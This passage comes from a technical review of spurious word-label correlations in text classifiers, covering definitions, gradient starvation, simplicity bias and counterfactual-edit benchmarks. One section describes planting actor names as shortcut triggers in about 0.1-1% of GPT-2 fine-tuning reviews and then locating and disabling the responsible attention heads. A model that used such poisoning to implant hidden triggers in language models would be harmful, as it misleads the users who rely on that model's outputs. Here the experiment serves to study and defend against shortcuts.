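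Gardner and colleagues tested the 28,000 words of SNLI, a large dataset for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found far more correlated words, including "for" and "to", than earlier studies that had looked mainly at purity. They also gave single words as input to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each of the three labels, they compared the 50 words that had the strongest evidence of a correlation to the 50 that had the weakest. The model assigned the label an average probability between 8 and 15 percentage points higher for the first group. So weak correlations can affect a model too, although Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently within a sentence.

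The test shows that a share differs from 50%, but not why. "Masterpiece" and "spielberg" both fail it, and the word "and" might too. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that "and" correlates more strongly with positive sentiment in IMDb reviews than "excellent" does.

### A toy grammar for restaurant reviews

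Eisenstein answered Gardner and colleagues with a small artificial language. Every sentence in it consists of a subject, a verb phrase and a description, as in "the pizza was delicious". The subject determines the topic, and the verb phrase and description together determine the sentiment.

A number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly the subject correlates with the sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi each have a probability of (1 + α)/4, while negative sentences about pizza and positive sentences about sushi each have (1 − α)/4. If α = 0.6, the probabilities are 40% and 10%, so 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" therefore predicts the label as well as "spielberg" does in the imaginary corpus. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence, because the grammar does not use the subject to determine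 it.

Eisenstein added negation to show that a label can also depend on a word without correlating with it. A positive sentence takes the form "was delicious" with probability β₊ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative sentence takes the form "was disappointing" with probability β₋ and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. Half of all sentences are positive. The table compares a perfectly balanced case with an invented but more realistic one, in which people use negation more often when complaining than when praising.

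| Sentence | Sentiment | Share if β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 | Share if β₊ = 0.95 and β₋ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was delicious" | Positive | 25% | 47.5% |
| "wasn't disappointing" | Positive | 25% | 2.5% |
| "was disappointing" | Negative | 25% | 40% |
| "wasn't delicious" | Negative | 25% | 10% |

In the balanced case, half of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't". Neither word correlates with the label, so the language satisfies the competency condition for these words. Yet replacing "wasn't" with "was", or "delicious" with "disappointing", reverses the sentiment of every sentence, and a program that ignored either word could do no better than guess.

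In the more realistic case, both words become predictive, even though nobody has introduced a bias in the ordinary sense. About 83% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and 80% of those with "wasn't" are negative. For "delicious" to stay at 50%, people who liked the food would have to use the word no more often than people who disliked it. Eisenstein shows that every kind of word needs its own coincidence like this, so a language with a larger grammar will almost never keep every word at 50%. A spurious correlation in the causal sense requires a departure from 50%, but identifying one also requires some knowledge of the task, for example that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who the actors are.

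This knowledge also helps to predict which correlations will fail on new texts. A group of reviewers could well prefer sushi, which would make α negative and turn "pizza" into a sign of complaint, but it is much harder to imagine reviewers for whom "amazing" means something bad. Eisenstein argues that word frequencies vary more from one kind of text to another than word meanings do. If so, the cues that are spurious in the causal sense are mostly also the ones that fail in new contexts.

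However, neither the causal definition nor the competency condition distinguishes "wasn't" from "delicious". Changing either word can reverse the sentiment, and either can correlate with the label. But only "delicious" expresses an opinion, and a classifier that treats every "not" as a complaint makes a recognisable mistake.

### Necessary and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this mistake with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity concerns texts that contain the word and carry the label. It is the probability that the label would change if someone replaced the word with another that fits the sentence. The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that lack the word and carry a different label. It is the probability that inserting the word would produce the label. In symbols,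 for a word w and a label y,

PN = P(label without w ≠ y | w present, label = y)

PS = P(label with w = y | w absent, label ≠ y)

Both probabilities are low for a director's name, so Joshi and colleagues call it irrelevant. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. Removing it from "not good" removes the complaint, but whether adding it produces a complaint depends on the words that follow. The table applies the definitions to all five cues. The last two columns follow Joshi and colleagues for "spielberg" and "not", and are estimates from ordinary usage for the other cues.

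| Cue | Spurious in the causal sense | Spurious under the competency view | Necessary for the label | Sufficient for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spielberg" | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| "horror" | Usually | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| "amazing" | No | Yes | If the text has no other praise | More often in short texts than in long ones |
| "not" | No | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| "3 out of 10" | No | Only if phrases count as features | If the text gives no other verdict | Unclear if the rest of the text disagrees |

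Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 − PS. This makes almost every word spurious to some degree, as they admit, because context can change any word's effect. Inserting "amazing" into a long complaint would seldom turn it into praise, so even "amazing" has a high spuriousness in long reviews. Their distinction between irrelevant and necessary words is more useful than this single number. It also lets them reply to Gardner and colleagues that a classifier's answer should depend on "not", and that relying on the word is a fault only when the classifier ignores the other words that decide what "not" does.

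To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace a word in 20 randomly chosen examples and then labelled the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation words and 0 for punctuation. Twenty examples give only a rough figure, and these came from the inference task, so the values for sentiment could differ.

The distinction affects how a tester should look for the fault. To check whether a classifier relies on "Spielberg", the tester only has to change the name and see whether the prediction changes. With "not", the prediction ought to change, so the tester needs texts that contain the word but have different labels. Such texts also differ in other words, and the classifier may fail because of those. Joshi and colleagues encountered this problem with word overlap, a cue in the inference task where two sentences share most of their words. On high-overlap pairs whose second sentence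 did not follow from the first, the same model was right 56.2% of the time in one test set and 93.6% in another. The harder set also contained grammatical constructions that were rare in the training data, so part of its low score may be unrelated to overlap.

### Estimating the probabilities from data

Relabelling altered texts by hand is slow, so Cheng, Li and colleagues estimate the two probabilities from existing labels. They were responding to a weakness in an earlier approach, which compares otherwise similar sentences with and without a word and classifies the word as causal if its average effect on the label is large. This approach can misclassify "excellent" as a spurious cue, because the word adds little to a sentence that already contains "marvellous". In Kindle book reviews, positive sentiment words raised the probability of a positive label by 0.547 on average when the rest of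 the sentence had as many positive as negative words, but by only 0.239 when the positive words in the rest of the sentence outnumbered the negative ones by three.

Their estimates require a further assumption, called monotonicity, which is that a word pushes the label in the same direction in every context. Suppose a positive word never turns a favourable text into an unfavourable one. Then every text that would be positive without the word is also positive with it, and only the remainder of the positive texts owe their label to the word. For texts that are alike in all other words, this gives

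PN = 1 − P(positive | without w) / P(positive | with w)

PS = 1 − P(negative | with w) / P(negative | without w)

Suppose "excellent" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.40 to 0.90 in a sentence with no other praise. Its effect is 0.50, its necessity 0.56 and its sufficiency 0.83. In a sentence that already contains "marvellous", suppose it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99. The effect and the necessity both fall to 0.09, but the sufficiency rises to 0.90. In this example, only sufficiency still identifies "excellent" as a sentiment word when the sentence contains other praise.

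Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for "excellent", but not for "not", which makes "good" worse and "bad" better. Cheng, Li and colleagues mention "not", "never" and "hardly" as words that may violate it. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the words that made it necessary to separate the two probabilities. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ranks words by a weighted sum of the two values and treats the highest-ranked share as causal. This is practical for training, but a word that is necessary but not sufficient can get the same rank as one that is sufficient but not necessary.

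### The disagreement over "amazing"

Gardner and colleagues call "amazing" a red herring when the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. They do not deny that the word usually goes with praise, or that the correlation can help a classifier of film reviews. On the causal view, "amazing" is part of what a sentiment classifier is supposed to detect. The crowd workers who rewrote reviews for Kaushik and colleagues used the word to express sentiment.

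Schwartz and Stanovsky raise two objections to the competency view, although they share its premise that context can make any word misleading. One is that balancing single words is not enough. In a training set of four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. But a model that memorises the pairs will label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Similarly, even if "3" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, "3 out of 10" can still predict a negative review.

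The remedy would be to balance pairs of words as well, then longer combinations. But a whole review is also a combination of words, so balancing every combination would give each review an equal share of both labels and leave a classifier nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones.

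Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that readers need the usual meanings of words. A comment that says only "Amazing!" could be sarcastic, but without further context most people will take it as praise, and a program that has never learned this default would have to guess. The default can also mislead, as when they gave a model fine-tuned on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the writer was pleased. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for tracing a prediction back to the input all placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They acknowledge that this is a single sentence, so it shows that the error occurs but not how often. They would prefer a model that declines to answer for such sentences.

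Much of the disagreement comes from using "spurious" for two different purposes. A test set in which "amazing" appears equally often with both labels can show whether a classifier understands negation and sarcasm, because counting the word no longer helps. A classifier's score on this set does not estimate how well it would do on ordinary reviews, where the word is good evidence. Gardner and colleagues say that balanced data is presumably needed for training too. Their case for this is weaker, because a designer who removed every word that fails their test would lose "amazing" and "masterpiece" as well as "Spielberg".

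### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Few researchers choose between these definitions explicitly. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a review of how researchers use the term, found very few papers that relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition. In 44% of the papers, the objection to a correlation was that it would not generalise to new data; in 36%, that it was irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it was harmful; and in 18%, that a person would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason.

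The causal definition best suits a designer who wants to detect opinions. Under this definition, a spurious cue is a word that predicts the label in the data but does not bear on the opinion expressed. "Spielberg" and "horror" usually qualify, while "amazing", "3 out of 10" and "not" do not. But a designer who treats "not" like "amazing" will miss the errors that Joshi and colleagues describe, so necessity and sufficiency are worth considering before deciding how to test a cue. The competency condition is better suited to building difficult test sets. Someone who only wants to predict star ratings on a single site may need to know only whether a correlation will last.

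A designer should avoid some correlations because they are harmful, even if they are real and stable. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend default meanings in general but make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between a profession and a gender or race.

None of the definitions establishes whether a particular classifier uses a cue. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screening test that uses texts in which the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. The test compares how often the classifier predicts the cue's label for these texts and for control texts without the cue. The imaginary model that treats Spielberg's name as praise would fail this test. A classifier that relied too heavily on "amazing" and so misread negative reviews containing it could also fail, even though the word does express an opinion and is not spurious in the causal sense.

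## Why training favours frequent cue words

In the argument about Goodhart's law, we assumed that training adopts whichever predictors are easiest to learn. For a bag-of-words classifier, we can use a word's frequency and purity to calculate how easy it is to learn. This explains why "spielberg" can get a larger weight than "masterpiece", even though "masterpiece" predicts the label better. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules over complex ones, which researchers have proved for a few small networks and observed in larger ones.

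### The first step of training

Suppose that every weight starts at zero and that the classifier records only whether a word occurs in a text, so that x is 1 or 0. The program corrects the weights by gradient descent, which means that each step moves them a short distance in the direction that lowers the average loss. A text with label y and score s pushes the weight of every word in it by

y / (1 + e^(ys))

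and has no effect on the weights of other words.

At the start all scores are zero, so the denominator is 2 for every text. A positive review that contains "spielberg" pushes the word's weight up by one half, and a negative one pushes it down by one half. If f is the frequency of a word that predicts a positive label and p is its purity, the average push over all the reviews is

½ · f · p − ½ · f · (1 − p) = ½ · f · (2p − 1)

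In the imaginary corpus, this gives ½ × 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.012 for "spielberg" and ½ × 0.006 × 0.9 = 0.0027 for "masterpiece". The weight of "spielberg", the more common but less reliable cue, therefore grows about 4.4 times as fast.

Higher purity can't make up for a difference in frequency this large. Even if every review with "masterpiece" were positive, the push on that word would be only 0.003, a quarter of the push on "spielberg". The z-test for departures from 50% also favours common words, but less strongly, because z grows with the square root of the number of reviews.

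### Stopping early and penalising large weights

The advantage of frequency disappears if training continues for long enough. Suppose that a word is the only one in the review with a weight, and call that weight w. The model then gives every review containing the word the same probability of being positive, σ(w), where σ is the logistic function, and the average push is

f · (p − σ(w))

The weight stops growing when σ(w) equals p, which happens at w = ln(p / (1 − p)). This value is 1.39 for "spielberg" and 2.94 for "masterpiece". A word's frequency affects how quickly its weight reaches this value, but not the value itself.

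The table shows the two weights after different numbers of steps, assuming each step uses the whole corpus and moves each weight by exactly the average push.

| Steps | "spielberg" | "masterpiece" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| No limit | 1.39 | 2.94 |

"Masterpiece" overtakes "spielberg" as evidence of praise only after about 880 training steps. A developer who stops before then gets a classifier that treats the director's name as the stronger evidence. Developers often stop early to help prevent overfitting.

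Regularisation, another common protection against overfitting, has a similar effect. The usual form adds a penalty of ½λw² to the average loss for each weight w, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on the size of the weight, but a weight for "spielberg" lowers the loss on 400 reviews and a weight for "masterpiece" on only 60. With λ = 0.01, the weights settle at 0.61 for "spielberg" and 0.23 for "masterpiece". With λ = 0.001 they are almost equal, at 1.21 and 1.15, and with λ = 0.0001 "masterpiece" has the larger weight, 2.33 against 1.37. When the penalty is very strong, each weight settles at approximately the push from the first step divided by λ, so further training does not remove the more frequent word's advantage.

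These figures leave out the other words in a review, whose weights would also change to fit its label. They are also based on plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients, which should reduce the advantage of common words.

### How one cue slows the learning of another

When words occur together, a cue that the classifier learns early slows its learning of the others. Once "spielberg" has a weight of 1.39, a positive review that contains the name raises the weights of its words by 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the review also contains "masterpiece", that word's weight grows more slowly, even though the review is just as good an example of praise. A negative review with the name lowers the weights of its words by 0.8, so exceptions to the cue have more influence. If a cue has no exceptions in the training data, training doesn't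 correct it.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with two perfectly reliable features. Every example of the first class has the common feature, and a fraction q also have the rare one. Examples of the second class have neither. Training stops when the network reaches a chosen confidence on all examples of the first class.

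The log-odds the network gives to an example with only the rare feature are provably at most q times the log-odds it has reached for the common one, where q is the fraction of examples that have the rare feature. For instance, if the network has reached 99% confidence on the common feature, its log-odds are 4.6. If 10% of the examples have the rare feature, the log-odds for that feature alone are at most 0.46, or a confidence of 61%.

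| Share of examples with the rare feature | Highest possible confidence if training stops at 99% | Highest possible confidence if training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

Training for longer helps very little when the feature is rare. The proof requires strong assumptions, including that the classes are easy to separate and that the network's starting weights already respond to them differently.

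To test the idea, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened pictures of dogs, darkened pictures of cats and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified every altered test picture correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to the frequency of the brightness cue. But brightness is also a much simpler cue than an animal's shape, so the experiment can't show whether frequency or simplicity mattered.

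*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a related result that doesn't depend on when training stops. It covers very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their weights, trained with the logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. If two features overlap slightly in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the fully trained network's response to the weaker one. In an example with points on a plane, a tiny shift in the data allowed a network to separate two classes by their horizontal position alone, and it then ignored the vertical position. Longer training, several forms of regularisation and a switch to Adam did not change this.

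Gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature keeps a model from learning weaker ones, can prevent overfitting if new texts have the same dominant features as the training texts. It becomes a problem when the dominant feature is a name and the reviews that matter are the ones where that name suggests the wrong sentiment.

### Simple rules before complex ones

A classifier can use "spielberg" or "masterpiece" by checking for a single word, but it has to combine two words to interpret "not good". In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied what networks do when a simple rule and a complex rule both fit the labels. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it.

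In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and each image in the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images perfectly, but replacing the photographs at random did not change their predictions. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn from.

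In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the complex features could predict all of them. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the same kind of network reached 100%. In the bag-of-words calculation, the classifier eventually relies more on the more reliable cue, but these networks relied on the less reliable one even after an extensive search for better training settings.

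Their proof covers only a network with one hidden layer, trained on artificial data with the hinge loss, which measures error differently from the logistic loss. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defined the bias more rigorously and showed that it occurs in networks of the same depth. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method for finding networks that do use the photographs, so the bias can be overcome in at least one of the original experiments.

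A more recent proof, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), is closer to the problem of sentiment. It covers a task where the label depends on whether two features agree, and a third, irrelevant feature usually matches the label. Eisenstein's restaurant language has the same structure when its negations are balanced, with "pizza" as the irrelevant feature. "Wasn't" and "delicious" each have a purity of 50%, so the formula for the first step gives a push only to "pizza".

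LaBonte and Muthukumar trained both layers of a two-layer network with the logistic loss and gradient descent on small batches of new examples. They proved that the network's response to the irrelevant feature grows exponentially at first. The loss soon becomes low on examples where this feature matches the label, which slows further learning, and the response to the real rule remains weak. As the number of input features increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the irrelevant feature matches the label and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough examples for the network to learn the real rule if the irrelevant feature were absent.

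The proof requires exceptions to become increasingly rare as the number of input features grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the real rule as well, without forgetting the irrelevant feature. Their result therefore applies best to cues that are almost perfectly pure, and less well to "spielberg", which has a purity of only 80%.

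Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for less extreme cases. They proved for very wide networks that a spurious feature dominates at the beginning of training if

strength of the spurious feature × (2p − 1) > strength of the real feature

where p is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. The factor 2p − 1 is the same as in the first step of logistic regression. At a purity of 80%, the spurious feature must be more than 1.67 times as strong as the real one. When the condition holds, the expected score on the exceptions has the wrong sign for a time, but the theorem doesn't establish what happens later.

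More training data may also change which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the rule and the labels together. A complex rule takes longer to describe than a simple one, but leaves fewer exceptions to list. As the dataset grows, the simple rule's list of exceptions grows too, until the complex rule gives the shorter total description. In tests with partly artificial data, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order the theory predicts. Collecting more texts in the same way adds exceptions to a cue, so it may make a network less dependent on the cue even though the cue's purity doesn't change.

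Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate in practice. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and seem to favour simple patterns only because those are common. A preference for simplicity would explain why a sentiment classifier learns "spielberg" before "not good", but not why it learns "spielberg" before "masterpiece". Both are single words, so that difference must come from something other than simplicity, such as frequency.

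### Cue words in pretrained models

Most of these proofs concern small or idealised networks trained from scratch, while pretrained models start with more features they could use instead of single words. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three pretrained models, BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa, to judge whether two Chinese questions have the same meaning. They called a word biased if it occurred at least three times in the training data and at least 80% of the examples containing it had the same label. About 41% of the 238,766 training examples contained such a word.

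When the models saw examples with biased words first, the training loss fell faster than in random order, and it fell more slowly when they saw them last. Du and colleagues conclude that the models learn these examples more easily. A method for estimating how much each word contributes to a prediction also ranked biased words among the top four more often than it did randomly chosen words. But examples with biased words may differ from the rest in other ways, for instance by being shorter or having clearer answers. To measure the effect of a cue by itself, an experimenter has to control which texts contain it.

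### Actor names planted in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this with actors' names in IMDb reviews. They used a program to find the names in each review so they could replace them with others of the same gender. They cut each review to two sentences, around an actor's name where possible, which gave 24,862 training reviews. In a small share of these, they planted a "good" actor in positive reviews and a "bad" actor in negative ones. They chose four pairs of actors arbitrarily, including Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, and trained a separate model for each pair.

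The classifier was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Eshuijs and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer "A" for a negative review and "B" for a positive one. They tested it on about 10,000 reviews in three versions, with the original actor, the good actor and the bad actor. The table shows the average accuracy over the four pairs when 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name. (The paper prints 0.03% in one place, but its count of 72 reviews corresponds to 0.3%.)

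| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name suggested the wrong label, accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones. The same names raised accuracy when they suggested the right label.

Eshuijs and colleagues report that when names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified all the reviews with a misleading name. Their detailed results are slightly less extreme, since GPT-2 still correctly classified between 1% and 7% of the negative reviews with a good actor, depending on the pair.

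At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, accuracy on negative reviews fell by about 15 points when the good actor was Morgan Freeman or Cate Blanchett, but by less than one point when it was Meryl Streep or Tom Hanks. With only one model per pair at each frequency, we can't tell whether the names caused this difference or it arose by chance during training.

The planted names in these tests had a purity of 100%, but Eshuijs and colleagues also tried lower purities at a frequency of 0.1%. At a purity of 80%, the same as that of "spielberg" in the imaginary corpus, misleading names still reduced accuracy by an average of 4 points. In the first training step of a bag-of-words classifier, such a name would get a push of only 0.0003, a fortieth of the push on "spielberg". GPT-2 can probably learn from so few examples because fine-tuning changes many weights at once and the model already has features that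 distinguish one name from another.

The shortened reviews may exaggerate the effect, because a name is more useful to a classifier when it can learn less from the rest of the text. Two sentences contain less evidence of the writer's opinion than a whole review. GPT-2 reached only 77% accuracy with the original names, whereas a bag-of-words classifier reaches about 88% on full IMDb reviews.

### How a name reaches the prediction

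Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that process the planted names. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

To find the important components, the researchers used a method called path patching, which runs the model three times:

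1. The model reads a positive review with the bad actor's name, and the researchers record the difference between its scores for the two labels.
2. It reads the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and they store the output of every component.
3. It reads the first version again, but they replace the output of one component with the stored output from the second run.

If the difference between the label scores changes a lot in the third run, that component helps carry the effect of the name. The researchers can also pass the replaced output only to selected later components to trace the route backwards from the prediction.

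In 200 reviews, three attention heads near the end of the network had the largest direct effects, with one much larger than the others. These heads got their information mainly from MLPs, especially the one in the first layer. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that the early MLPs retrieve features associated with the name and that the late heads use them to push the prediction towards a label. The strongest head also attended more to planted names than to random ones. GPT-2 processes each word without access to later words, so the information that favours a label can be present at the name before the model has processed the rest of the review.

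To check how much of the effect follows this route, they gave the model reviews with random names but inserted the signals that the bad actor's name had produced along the route. For positive reviews, the bad actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points compared with a random name, and the inserted signals alone lowered it by 11.0 points, or 57% of the full effect. For negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy, the inserted signals reproduced 69% of the improvement. Most of the effect therefore follows this route, but a substantial part reaches the prediction in some other way.

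Eshuijs and colleagues also developed a method for finding cue words, which estimates how much each word contributes to the output of the attention heads that most strongly favour one label. In a review that ended with "4/10", the method scored the "10" highest. In another review, to which nobody had added a name, it scored the end of "Tarantino" highest. "Tarantino" may be a naturally occurring cue, though a single review is weak evidence.

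With the heads disabled, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. The bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than one point, down from about 20, but the good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points, down from about 41. The researchers acknowledge that later heads can sometimes perform the function of disabled ones.

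The method may work less well for rarer cues. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted fewer names, the effect was spread over more components, and at the lowest frequencies the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones. They studied only actors' names in one small model, so other cues may be processed by different components. Only tests on naturally occurring cues can show whether newer models have the same weakness.

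## What sentiment benchmarks show when the text is altered

Eshuijs and colleagues planted the actors' names themselves, so they knew which cue GPT-2 could learn. With a classifier trained on ordinary reviews, a tester doesn't know which cues it uses, and ordinary test reviews won't reveal them because they contain the same cues. The tester can instead make small changes to the test reviews. The classifier's answer should change if the opinion is reversed but the director, genre and plot are left alone, and it should stay the same if a name is replaced but the opinion is left alone. Researchers call both kinds of change counterfactual edits.

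The best-known tests of this kind date from 2018 to 2020. They cover the classifiers of those years, from word-count models to BERT, but not later language models.

### Reversing the opinion in film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues dropped the longest fifth of the IMDb training reviews to keep the editing manageable, then drew 2,500 of the rest at random, half of them positive. They gave each review to two crowd workers, who each revised it to reverse the sentiment while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on a revision and earned 65 cents for it. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% as spam or because the sentiment had not changed. They accepted neither revision for 60 reviews. For each of the other 2,440, they paired the original with one revision, and used 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

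The workers reversed opinions in many ways. One turned "thoroughly captivating" into "thoroughly mind numbing". Another changed a film world that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic". A third put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?" A classifier that counts words can easily detect a swapped adjective but will probably miss the sarcasm.

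When two workers edited the same review, on average only 25.5% of the places that either worker changed were changed by both. The figure was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. A worker's edits therefore show one way to reverse the opinion in a review but don't identify every word that expresses it.

### Accuracy on the revised reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers. Two of them, a support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes, add up evidence from single words. The Bi-LSTM is a neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions, and the ELMo model is a similar network that starts from pretrained word features. The fifth was BERT. The table shows their accuracy on the 488 original and 488 revised test reviews after training on the originals, the revisions or both.

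| Classifier | Trained on 1,707 originals: originals / revisions | Trained on 1,707 revisions: originals / revisions | Trained on both: originals / revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0% / 51.0% | 58.3% / 91.2% | 83.7% / 87.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% / 47.3% | 50.9% / 88.7% | 86.1% / 91.2% |
| ELMo | 81.9% / 66.7% | 63.8% / 82.0% | 85.0% / 92.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% / 55.7% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 81.5% / 92.0% |
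| BERT | 87.4% / 82.2% | 80.4% / 90.8% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

After training on the original reviews, the SVM classified 80.0% of the originals correctly but only 51.0% of the revised ones. It was responding to some of the edits rather than guessing, although 51.0% is close to chance. Each revision has the opposite label from its original, so if the SVM had ignored the edits, it would have been right on only the 20% of revisions whose originals it had misclassified. It must therefore have changed its answer correctly for at least 31% of the pairs. In many of the other pairs, the edits were probably too weak to outweigh the rest of the review.

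A classifier that adds up word weights gives a review the score s = u + e, where u comes from the words the worker left alone and e from the words the worker changed. Suppose a complaint about a horror film has u = −1 and e = −0.8. It scores −1.8, and the classifier correctly labels it negative. If the worker's new words have a total weight of +0.8, the revised review scores −0.2, and the classifier still labels it negative although it is now favourable. The classifier gets both versions right only if the changed words outweigh the unchanged ones.

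BERT lost only 5.2 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have helped, because it used a much larger collection of text in which the correlations found in film reviews may not hold.

Training on more reviews of the same kind did not close the gap. After training on 19,000 original reviews, BERT scored 93.2% on originals and 88.3% on revisions. The SVM rose to 87.8% on originals and 60.9% on revisions, while naive Bayes fell from 47.3% to 42.8% on revisions. With 488 test reviews, each BERT score has a margin of error of two to three points, so its 4.9-point drop is only a rough estimate.

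### What classifiers learn from the unedited words

Kaushik and colleagues tested how much the unedited words predict on their own by deleting the edited passages from the original training reviews and training the classifiers on what was left. The remaining text was compatible with either label, because the workers had kept it when they reversed the opinion. Yet on complete original reviews, the SVM reached 57.8%, naive Bayes 59.1% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, scores that chance would rarely produce with 488 test reviews. ELMo, at 50.3%, and BERT, at 49.2%, did no better than guessing. The test may understate what the unedited words contribute, because the classifiers were trained on reviews with gaps but tested on complete ones.

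The weights of the linear models showed which words these were. Apart from "romantic", the heavily weighted positive words included "will", "my", "has", "especially", "life", "works", "both", "it", "its", "lives" and "gives". Apart from "horror", the negative ones included "own", "jesus", "cannot", "even", "instead", "minutes", "your", "effort", "script", "seems" and "something". Some of these words have a plausible link to sentiment. A critic can praise a film by writing that it "works", and "minutes" fits a complaint about wasted time. A strange word near the top of the list is therefore a reason to test the classifier but doesn't prove that it is faulty.

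Classifiers trained only on revisions, in turn, did worse on originals. The SVM's accuracy fell from 91.2% on revisions to 58.3% on originals. When a negative review of a horror film is edited into a positive one, it still contains "horror", so the classifier learns to associate the word with positive reviews. BERT also lost more accuracy going from revisions to originals than the reverse, 10.4 points compared with 5.2.

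Classifiers trained on both originals and revisions had high accuracy on both. To check whether having twice as many texts explained this, Kaushik and colleagues also trained on 3,400 originals. The SVM then scored only 54.3% on revisions, compared with 87.3% after training on the mixture. On originals, the SVM scored 1.4 points lower and BERT 1.7 points lower with the mixture than with the same number of originals, but the other three classifiers scored higher.

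### Why correlations can look unchanged after editing

A later analysis by Gardner and colleagues seems to contradict this result. They plotted the correlations between words and labels in IMDb reviews before and after editing, and saw no apparent difference in the overall pattern. Researchers wrote these edits instead of crowd workers, but every edit also reversed the label. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, almost all the correlations disappeared after editing.

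They explain the contrast by how often an edit changes the label. In their rejection model, a word's purity in the originals is 1/(2 − r), where r is the probability of rejecting a negative text that contains it. Let s be the probability that an edit reversed the label of an edited text containing the word, and let e be the share of those texts in which the editor inserted the word. The positive share among edited texts with the word is then

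(1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r)

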